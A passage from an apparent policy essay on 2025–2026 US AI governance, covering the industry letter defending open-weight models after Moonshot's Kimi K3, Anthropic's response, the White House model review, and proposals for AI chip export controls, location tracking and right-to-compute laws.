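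The AI industry decided that SB 53 wasn't worth fighting, though it was still willing to fight stricter rules. SB 53 mostly required what leading companies already did. Twenty of them had promised safety plans at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and many had since published them. CSIS attributes the removal of audit requirements in California and New York to industry opposition, even though Newsom's own experts had recommended outside testing. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored RAISE in the New York Assembly.

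The role of Newsom's ambitions is harder to assess. Many people expected him to run for president in 2028, and in 2024 he had reason to avoid offending wealthy donors in his own state. A year later, signing an AI safety law let him contrast himself with President Trump. He was ambitious in both years, so ambition can explain his different decisions only if signing had become less politically risky. Signing had become less risky, largely because Wiener had removed the parts that companies objected to most.

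The difference in the bills' design is therefore the best single explanation, and the federal retreat probably helped. The comparison can't show which change mattered most, because Wiener dropped the shutdown duty, the liability for harm and the responsibility for derivatives all at once. Responsibility for derivatives was the worst of the three for Mozilla and EleutherAI, while liability was probably the worst for companies that kept their weights private.

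## How did the 2026 defence of open-weight models form, and what did it obtain?

A law like SB 53 can bind a company that publishes weights in the United States, but it has little power over one in China. In July 2026 federal officials discussed getting round this by restricting the American companies that use or host Chinese models. The technology industry responded with a public letter, which more than 270 organisations had signed by August 3.

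### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Officials had considered such limits before. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department thought about adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2025. This would in effect have barred Americans from using the developers' models without a licence. The department also circulated draft rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who didn't want regulation to stifle innovation blocked all of these plans.

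In June 2026, the administration was still holding off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. A panel from several departments had approved the additions, but the administration wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

In mid-July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shepard (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the news rattled investors and that policymakers in Washington began to talk of a crackdown on Chinese AI. By then some of the people who had resisted the earlier plans, such as the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left the government.

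On July 21 Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, meaning that it had trained K3 on Fable's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. The journalist Mike Masnick reported that several people he spoke to didn't see how the alleged distillation was possible (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). Because the June order took Fable offline, the public had been able to use it for only about three weeks before K3 appeared. That short period makes Fable an unlikely source of most of K3's ability, but it doesn't rule out distillation, which a developer can use late in training.

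The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a later *New York Times* account of the debate inside the administration. Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles spent weeks considering options that included sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

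These options would mostly have restricted companies, and officials would have had little chance of finding a hobbyist who had already downloaded a model. But most businesses run large models on rented machines, so a rule for cloud companies would have stopped much commercial use without restricting anyone's own computer.

### Twenty-five names, then more than 270

Nvidia and Microsoft led the response. Nvidia's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories when it came out on July 24, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X. The three leading American developers of closed models, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were not among them, and their absence soon got as much attention as the letter.

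OpenAI signed almost at once and was among the 32 signatories reported the next day in Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Google also signed that weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 companies on August 2. A day later, Microsoft put the number at more than 270, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

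### What the letter argues

The letter compares open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the Internet, and argues that American leadership in AI depends more on a strong open ecosystem than on any single advanced model. It doesn't mention China, Moonshot or K3.

The letter first argues that open weights widen access, because start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model without training one themselves or paying top prices for every task. It also says that open weights increase competition, both among model developers and among the companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications. It adds that customers gain control, because they can keep their data to themselves and aren't tied to one provider. The Fable shutdown had just shown Fable's customers the risk of depending on a provider, though the letter doesn't cite it.

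These three arguments explain why people want open models but have little bearing on whether anyone should publish a dangerous one. On that question, the letter relies on its fourth argument, about security. It says that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models. It also says that outsiders can study an open model and repair its weaknesses, whereas a closed model may fail in ways they can't detect, and that if everyone relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure.

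The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Developers can't control them after release, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that prohibition is the wrong response because defenders need the models too. That is a reasonable argument about hacking, but it would be much harder to make about biological weapons, which the letter never mentions.

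The letter also takes no clear position on testing models before release. It favours rigorous evaluation and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". A supporter of compulsory testing could sign that, and so could someone who wants no rules until a disaster happens. This vagueness probably helped the letter collect signatures so fast.

Only the passage on distillation surprised Willison. It describes using one model's outputs to train or improve another as a widely used technique with a long tradition. The letter accepts that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, and calls for the government to address them through targeted legal and commercial measures instead of sweeping restrictions. It doesn't specify which distillation is unlawful, although the officials' case against K3 depended on that. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite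 against open models*, OpenAI had been warning against distillation that same week, but it could still sign the letter.

### The signatories by what they sell

The later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 273 names. The table groups some of them by main business, though several would fit in more than one row.

| Main business | Some signatories | What broad limits on open models could cost them |
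|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell | Sales to customers who run their own models |
| Renting out computers | Amazon, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Together AI | Income from hosting models that others publish |
| Publishing open models | Meta, Mistral, Reflection, Arcee AI | Their own products |
| Tools for sharing or running models | Hugging Face, Ollama, LM Studio | Much of what their users run |
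| Business software | ServiceNow, Box, Notion, Replit | A cheaper supply of AI for their products |
| Computer security | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler | Models they can run on real attack data |
| Investment | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, General Catalyst | The value of start-ups that build on open models |
| Mainly closed models | OpenAI, Google | Little, since open models compete with their main products |
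| Nonprofit work | Linux Foundation, Mozilla, EleutherAI | Freedom to publish and study models |

Most of the signatories sell products used with models, such as the chips they run on or software built around them, and people buy more of these products when models are cheap. DoorDash, Spotify and Uber are on the list as large users of software. Google is a mixed case because it rents out computers but also sells access to its own closed models.

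No university, hospital or library signed the letter, and neither did EFF or any other well-known civil-liberties group. In the 1990s, by contrast, cryptographers and privacy advocates were prominent in the coalition against the Clipper chip from the start. Nvidia and Microsoft may have asked only companies to sign, and people outside business also objected to a ban. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Still, the letter is weak evidence that limits on computation unite people who have no commercial interest in the matter. It mainly shows how many kinds of company now have a commercial reason to oppose such limits.

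OpenAI's signature may not be stronger evidence, even though a ban on its cheapest competitors would have helped the company. OpenAI gave up nothing by signing, and its absence from the list had begun to embarrass it.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic didn't sign. In a statement it published on July 27, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

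He described two fears and argued that a ban would address neither. The greater one is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has, and use it for military superiority or to repress its own people. Whether the weights are public doesn't matter to this threat, and the most dangerous model might be one that China's army keeps secret. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have goals their developers didn't intend. He thinks open weights may raise this risk, because their use is very difficult to monitor and they are impossible to withdraw, but he wants testing to settle whether they do. He argued that stopping American businesses from using them wouldn't help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

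Amodei supports three other measures. The first is to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to stop smuggling. China makes few advanced chips itself, so he expects this to limit the models it can train. The second is a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which lets a developer get a better model than its chips would otherwise allow. The third is mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models such as those from start-ups and universities. He admits that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

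He agreed with much of the letter, including its points about access and customer control and its call for targeted measures against distillation. He disputed the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access to capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, whereas making and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case.

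Amodei overstated the letter's confidence. The letter says that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and it never claims that defenders gain more than attackers. But it cites the benefit to defenders as its reason for rejecting prohibition, and that reason only works if the benefit outweighs what attackers gain. The signatories offered nothing to counter his example from biology.

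The practical disagreement is about the third measure. If somebody finds a fault in a closed model after release, its developer can add a filter or switch the model off, and Anthropic did both with Fable under government pressure. An open-weight developer can't publish unless its model passes the test first. So the same test would be stricter for open models, even under a law that treated everyone alike. That may be justified, because a mistake in an open model is harder to undo. Masnick claimed in his headline that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes open models good, and he objected particularly strongly to treating distillation as theft. He compared distillation to reading, and found the complaint strange from a company that had built a library of pirated books to train its own models.

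### Who was protecting what

Each side accused the other of using public arguments to protect its business. On July 19 David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI labs or their allies proposed a way to ban open-source models. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both planning to go public, had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national-security grounds.

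Amodei's denial is compatible with the last of these reports, because limits on chips and distillation restrict Chinese rivals and he supports them openly. The anonymous claim about repeated proposals to ban open models does not identify a company. If it refers to Anthropic, it is harder to reconcile with his denial.

Anthropic's three measures would also help Anthropic. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and a crackdown on distillation protects the product it sells. Testing is a less convincing example, since Anthropic's own models would be tested too. It had endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and let the attorney general seek penalties, while OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. Refusing to sign also hurt Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes a company at odds with policymakers, partners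 and developers, although customers kept paying its high prices.

On the other side, Nvidia had more at stake than open models, since Amodei's first measure would close the Chinese market to its best chips. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power, with the security argument added on. That describes the companies' motives fairly well, but testers would have to determine whether an open model could help someone make a virus.

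### "Pacing the Frontier"

The day after Amodei's reply, employees of the leading AI companies published a different letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support international work on technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI development as AI systems take over more of it. The signers worried that AI systems were speeding up AI research while competition kept any company from slowing down. More than 1,100 people signed on the first day, and Willison reported 1,324 signers by August 2. They included Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI and now at Safe Superintelligence.

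Staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta signed this letter within days of their employers signing the other one. A person can consistently support both if they want free access to models some way behind the best ones and a slower pace for the best. But the two aims conflict if an open model reaches the frontier. Governments could ask a few companies to delay a closed model, but nobody can slow the use of weights that thousands of people have already copied.

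*Pacing the Frontier* also fits poorly with the theory that engineers' ideology drives opposition to rules about technology, because in it more than a thousand engineers asked the government to prepare the means of controlling their own work. They aren't typical engineers, though, since they work for the companies closest to the danger they describe, and few of them are likely to be volunteers who publish software in their spare time.

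### The review that left open models out

President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI on June 2, six weeks before K3 appeared. Brennan Center (2026) reads it as an attempt to address the risks of advanced models within an administration that dislikes regulation. The order set up a voluntary review in which the government can examine certain models up to 30 days before release. It also ruled out a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so open-weight developers already had a written assurance against compulsory licences.

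The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department forced Fable and Mythos offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. OpenAI released the model widely only after the administration approved in July.

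Officials presented the details of the review to AI companies on August 4 but decided not to publish them, so outsiders know about them only from people who spoke to reporters. Only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would be asked to submit them for testing, and submission would be voluntary. Open models made by American companies are exempt, according to Ramkumar (2026) in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a *Wall Street Journal* report. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites sources who described the exemption as covering open models in general. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that the document explicitly says it does not restrict open models after their release.

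The difference between these versions matters little for Moonshot, because it would not have volunteered for an American review anyway. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI for the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said limits on using Chinese models were part of a separate fight about access and government purchasing.

The exemption wasn't worth much to American developers in August either. The review covers only models at the frontier of hacking ability, and the best open models were still some months behind. Ramkumar's sources thought that even Meta's and SpaceX's models might fall outside the review. The exemption would become valuable if an American company published weights that matched the best closed models, but skipping the review would also be most dangerous then. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which draws on the *Journal*, reports that open models might have to undergo review after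 a breakthrough in their abilities, in which case developers could lose the exemption just as they started to need it.

### How much the letter had to do with it

The letter came eleven days before the August meeting, and officials finished the framework only shortly before the meeting, so the letter could have influenced the text. But outsiders can't check whether an earlier draft covered open models, because the framework is secret and the White House hasn't explained the exemption.

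There are good reasons to think that officials would have exempted open models anyway. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that a voluntary review of downloadable models would achieve little, since anybody can remove their safeguards, and that the administration wanted American companies to build more of them. Consistent with the second reason, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in an interview that the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source". Semafor reported that he had already told reporters on July 2, when the review process began, that the president's aims depended on "securing and bolstering our open-source ecosystem". That was two weeks before K3 and three before the letter. Reflection AI, which later signed the letter, had also recently pitched the administration its own plan for open models.

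The industry has a better claim to have stopped the talk of a ban. After speaking to more than half a dozen current and former officials from government and industry, *The New York Times* reported that the administration changed course after the outcry and turned to making American models more competitive. The industry sources had some reason to exaggerate their influence. The letter was the public part of the campaign, but much of the work took place in private, as executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worked out their case in messages, calls and video meetings.

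Relations with China explain the retreat almost as well as the campaign does. President Xi Jinping was due to visit the United States in September, and people in the industry expected no harsh measures before then. In June, before there was any letter, the administration had spared DeepSeek to protect those relations, and officials had stopped four similar plans in 2025. Even without the campaign, there would probably have been no ban that summer. But the campaign may have mattered more than usual, because fewer opponents of a ban were left in the government.

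The letter had a clearer effect on the industry. Within a few days it publicly brought OpenAI and Google to its side, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American developer that hadn't signed.

### From August to December

The letter's signatories didn't get everything they wanted. They had asked the government for restraint, and for cheaper access to computing and shared training material. On August 20 the White House published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security that didn't include open-weight AI (Stan 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). A week later, officials were still considering a ban on Chinese open models, according to Hess (2026) in *US still pinning down AI approach*.

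By mid-October the government hadn't put the Chinese developers on the Entity List or adopted a general policy on distillation. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes a narrower response made up of bans on government purchases, technical defences and support for American competitors. Anthropic reported new industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models and, as a defence, stopped users from altering the record of a conversation, which is a way to extract the model's reasoning. These measures leave private companies free to download and run K3, and are close to the targeted commercial and legal measures that the July letter had recommended.

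The August framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it, including which models it covers.

In November the government moved towards the first of Amodei's three measures. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that it issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips, which lets Chinese developers use the chips without importing them. On November 12 the letter's best-known advocate, Huang, resigned from Nvidia during an internal investigation into his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy, as *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid investigation* (Revell, Kazin and Betz, 2026) reports. The commercial interests of the companies that signed have not changed, but their opponents in Washington can now make a more personal argument about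 China.

Members of Congress have meanwhile drafted bills on advanced AI. On December 2 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they lower the cost of AI across the economy (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

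## Can limits be placed in chips without reaching the computer at home?

Chip controls can affect a developer whom American law can't otherwise reach, which is partly why Amodei put them first in his reply to the open-weights letter. Anyone can copy a file of weights, but a few companies, led by Nvidia, design most of the chips that train advanced models, and one Taiwanese manufacturer makes nearly all of them.

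Most of these chips are graphics processors, or GPUs. Engineers developed GPUs to draw video games, but GPUs also suit AI because both jobs consist largely of multiplying grids of numbers. Nvidia sells data-centre GPUs for tens of thousands of dollars each and gaming cards for one or two thousand. A rule meant only for data-centre GPUs has to distinguish them from gaming cards, which do much the same arithmetic at a different speed.

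### Four kinds of control

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell the fastest AI chips to China. In 2023 officials settled on a score that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, well above the main limit of 4,800. These rules restrict sales but don't change the chip itself, so they don't limit what a smuggled chip can do.

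Location verification is meant to catch smuggling. In the version engineers discuss most, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be on the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so he would have to steal the key or keep the chip offline, and officials could treat a missing reply as a reason to inspect. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of such methods at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US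 Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

Usage reporting would let a regulator see what the chips are doing. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that data-centre chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a record of its training that accounted for the fingerprints. A simpler version would require cloud companies to report their large customers.

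Remote disabling is the most far-reaching limit that could be built into chips. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers described chips that run only while they hold a valid licence. Each licence would cover a limited amount of use, and a regulator could stop a chip by not renewing its licence.

| Control | Chips it would touch | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
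| Sales limits | Data-centre chips and the fastest gaming cards, when sold to restricted countries | Nothing after the purchase |
| Location verification | Advanced chips sent abroad | Secrecy about where the chip is |
| Usage reporting | Data-centre chips, usually in large numbers | Secrecy about large training runs |
| Remote disabling | Data-centre chips, in the main proposals | The final say over whether the machine works |

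### Nvidia between Washington and Beijing

In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require some way of checking where exported chips are. On July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a slower chip that the company had designed to stay within American export limits. The regulator cited the American calls for tracking and wanted Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a backdoor.

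Nvidia denied it. On August 5 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a hidden control in a chip is a weakness that hackers and hostile governments will eventually find, and he used the Clipper chip as his example. He did not object to monitoring software that the owner chooses to install.

Reber's argument is strong against remote disabling, because anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could disable chips in hospitals and banks as well as smuggled ones. It is weaker against a location check, which only has to return a signed number. Nvidia, Reber's employer, also had sales in China to protect.

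In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's engineers told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment, so the claim rests on Foster's word. But in the 1990s, too, companies made claims that officials were poorly placed to check.

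China's reaction suggests that a control can reduce sales before anyone installs it. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, although nobody had shown that it contained a backdoor. Americans who want China to have fewer chips may not mind losing those sales. It would matter more if buyers in Europe or the Gulf reacted the same way.

### Chips in the wrong place

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) quotes an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

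Late in 2026 the problem became a scandal. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips. American officials suspect that some went to China and that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, spied for China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, had not disclosed a relationship with her. He resigned after two weeks of revelations (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*) but was back in the job by the end of November.

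Nvidia says in its defence that it didn't know, that it never received a formal warning about Megaspeed, and that it stopped selling to the company voluntarily in June 2025. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, points out that Commerce Department investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records a month earlier. That request weakens the defence but also raises the question of why the department didn't block the sales itself. On December 1, two House committees questioned Huang in private for 11 hours. According to the Republican majority, he couldn't say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made.

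Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". The committee has also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main question was how Huang had put profits ahead of national security and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

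The government had already responded with the November rule on remote access to chips. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal. A data centre abroad now needs an American licence if it supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. If these are the same points as in the 2023 score, the limit equals about 760 H100 chips, far more than any household has.

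On November 30 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out GPUs, must run its Fleet Intelligence software if they are outside the United States (Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes (2026), *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*) and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Reber had defended monitoring that owners choose, but Nvidia now requires it of these customers as a condition of doing business.

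### The chip provisions in Congress

Three chip bills are likely to become part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than 50 years. The plan to include them dates from July, when Beijing denounced it as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker who needed to approve them, and he did so on December 3. As of December 5, neither chamber had voted on the final text.

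*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) summarises three bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad.

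The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or moves within a foreign country (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could choose signed replies to a server, or "periodic on-site audits" with nothing added to the chip. Owners would also have to report evidence of tampering. Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, objects that the deadline was originally 180 days and that smugglers can prepare for regular inspections.

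None of this would apply to a card bought and kept in Ohio. It is less clear that a gamer in Germany would be exempt, because the May 2025 version identified chips by export-control categories that include the fastest gaming cards. The Commerce Department would probably not check on such owners, since doing so would be expensive and catch few smugglers, but the choice would be up to the department.

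The dispute has involved a narrower set of interests than the fights over general-purpose computers. Nvidia and its trade association have led the opposition in Washington. Three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, wrote to congressional leaders in support of a bill to prevent AI chip smuggling, and acknowledged that they would profit (Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), relaying NBC). They are bootleggers in Yandle's sense, though unusually open about their interest. Last year Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed from the defence bill. At the hearing, Senator Jim Banks told Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against his bill, and "now you're saying you're for it?"

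The diversion affair probably explains much of the change since last year, which fits Zittrain's forecast that support for controls grows after a security failure. But it can't explain all of it, because congressional leaders were already moving the bills in July.

### What a home machine can run

A home user needs far less computing power to run a finished model than a company needs to train one, and the main constraint is memory. Gemma 3, which Google released in March 2025, comes in a version with 27 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 27 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to 4 bits slightly reduces accuracy but shrinks this to 13.5 gigabytes. The program must also store intermediate results for each token of the conversation. If those take a quarter of a megabyte per token, a conversation of 32,000 tokens needs another 8 gigabytes. The total of 21.5 gigabytes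 fits in the 24 gigabytes of memory on Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022.

DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights, so even at 4 bits each it needs about 336 gigabytes of memory. That would fill fourteen RTX 4090 cards and leave no room to process a conversation. The cards would have cost $22,400 at their launch price and can draw 6.3 kilowatts, while an ordinary American socket supplies at most 1.8.

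An owner can instead keep R1 in ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper but slower. R1 uses only about 37 billion of its weights for each token, or 18.5 gigabytes, and the machine must read all of them. Memory that delivers 100 gigabytes a second limits R1 to about five tokens a second. The gaming card's memory delivers about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so Gemma could in theory reach 74. A patient owner of a large workstation can therefore use R1 at home.

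People rarely do this to save money. At 50 tokens a second, the gaming card produces 180,000 tokens an hour and uses up to 0.45 kilowatt-hours, which cost about 7 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is roughly 38 cents of electricity per million tokens, not counting the price of the card. A cloud company can spread its costs across many customers using the same chip at once, so the home user is mostly paying for privacy and control.

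Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in August 2025 that the best models that fit on one top gaming card scored as well on tests as the most capable models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch cautioned that the real gap might be longer, since developers often tune small models for the tests. The UK AI Security Institute more recently estimated a gap of four to seven months in hacking, but that is for the leading open models of any size, most of which need a server. If Epoch's range still holds, a model that fits on a gaming card should match the June 2026 version of Fable on such tests between December 2026 and June 2027.

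A chip rule that doesn't cover home computers does nothing about dangerous models that people have already downloaded. It can slow the training of new ones, but only if that training needs many chips.

### Why a fixed threshold drifts

Chips improve, so a limit that once covered only exceptional machines eventually covers ordinary ones. In 1999 Apple's new Power Mac G4 was fast enough to fall under export controls meant for supercomputers. Apple advertised this, and the government soon raised the limit.

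The 2023 chip limit immediately affected a gaming card, the RTX 4090. The card scores 5,285, above the limit of 4,800, so Nvidia could no longer sell it freely in China and replaced it there with the RTX 4090 D, which scores 4,707. Americans could still buy the original.

Epoch AI has estimated that the performance a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years. At that rate, home cards would take four doublings, or about ten years, to cross a fixed limit set at 16 times the performance of today's home card.

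Thresholds on training, such as the 10²⁶ operations in California's SB 53, seem much less likely to reach home computers. An RTX 4090 does about 83 trillion operations a second, so it would need around 38,000 years to reach 10²⁶. But Epoch found that, as developers improved their methods, the computation needed to train an equally good model fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023.

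If both trends continued, the time a home card needs to train an equally capable model would shrink about fourfold a year (3 × 1.32), falling from 38,000 years to one year in a little under eight years. That is a long extrapolation, and it ignores the card's limited memory. Even then, nobody would cross the 10²⁶ threshold at home, but they could use far fewer operations to train a model as capable as those the threshold was meant to cover.

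If legislators leave the threshold alone, it stops covering the abilities that worried them. If they lower it by a factor of three each year to keep up, it gets closer to covering ordinary machines, and hobbyists and universities that had no reason to oppose the original law now have a reason to oppose the lower threshold.

### The right to compute

Some American legislators want to prevent this. Montana passed the first "right to compute" law in April 2025, when fear of Chinese competition was already slowing state regulation of AI, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) allows the government to restrict people's ability to "privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes" only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill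 a compelling government interest".

This resembles the strict test that American courts apply to laws restricting speech. The state must show that its purpose is of the highest importance and that no milder rule would achieve it. "Computational resources" includes hardware, software, algorithms and cryptography, so the test would apply to nearly all the restrictions discussed so far if Montana had imposed those restrictions.

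The Act is weaker than it sounds. It binds only state and local government, so it offers no protection against the Chip Security Act or any other federal export control. It also describes the restrictions as infringing fundamental rights to property and free expression. A court could read this as a separate condition, in which case the Act might add little to what the Montana constitution already protects. Its examples of compelling interests include fraud and harmful deepfakes but not biological weapons or large cyberattacks, though the list is open-ended and a judge would be very unlikely to refuse to add them.

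Senator Daniel Zolnikov sponsored the bill. Its title once referred to "shutdown capabilities" for critical infrastructure that AI controls, but legislators replaced these with a risk management policy. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, supports the bill. In *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (James Madison Institute, 2025), he argues that governments should punish harmful conduct rather than restrict tools, and objects to "arbitrary computational thresholds" in a Biden order on AI. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model laws for conservative state legislators, adopted a version of the bill in August 2025.

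Barkley named Ohio and New Hampshire as states that were following Montana by December 2025. Ohio legislators had introduced a similar bill, HB 392, and New Hampshire was considering a constitutional amendment, but neither state had enacted its proposal by then. No court is known to have applied Montana's test, so its effect can still only be judged from its wording.

### Whether chip rules would spread

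Readers of Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, debated this question after he defended "Plan A", a proposal to regulate AI chips. Several hobbyists feared the plan would affect the home workstations they build from old server parts. Others replied that it wouldn't affect today's consumer cards, and that training advanced models on them is far too slow to be practical. One owner of a gaming card had looked into renting it out for AI training and found that it would earn a few dollars a month, barely more than the electricity would cost.

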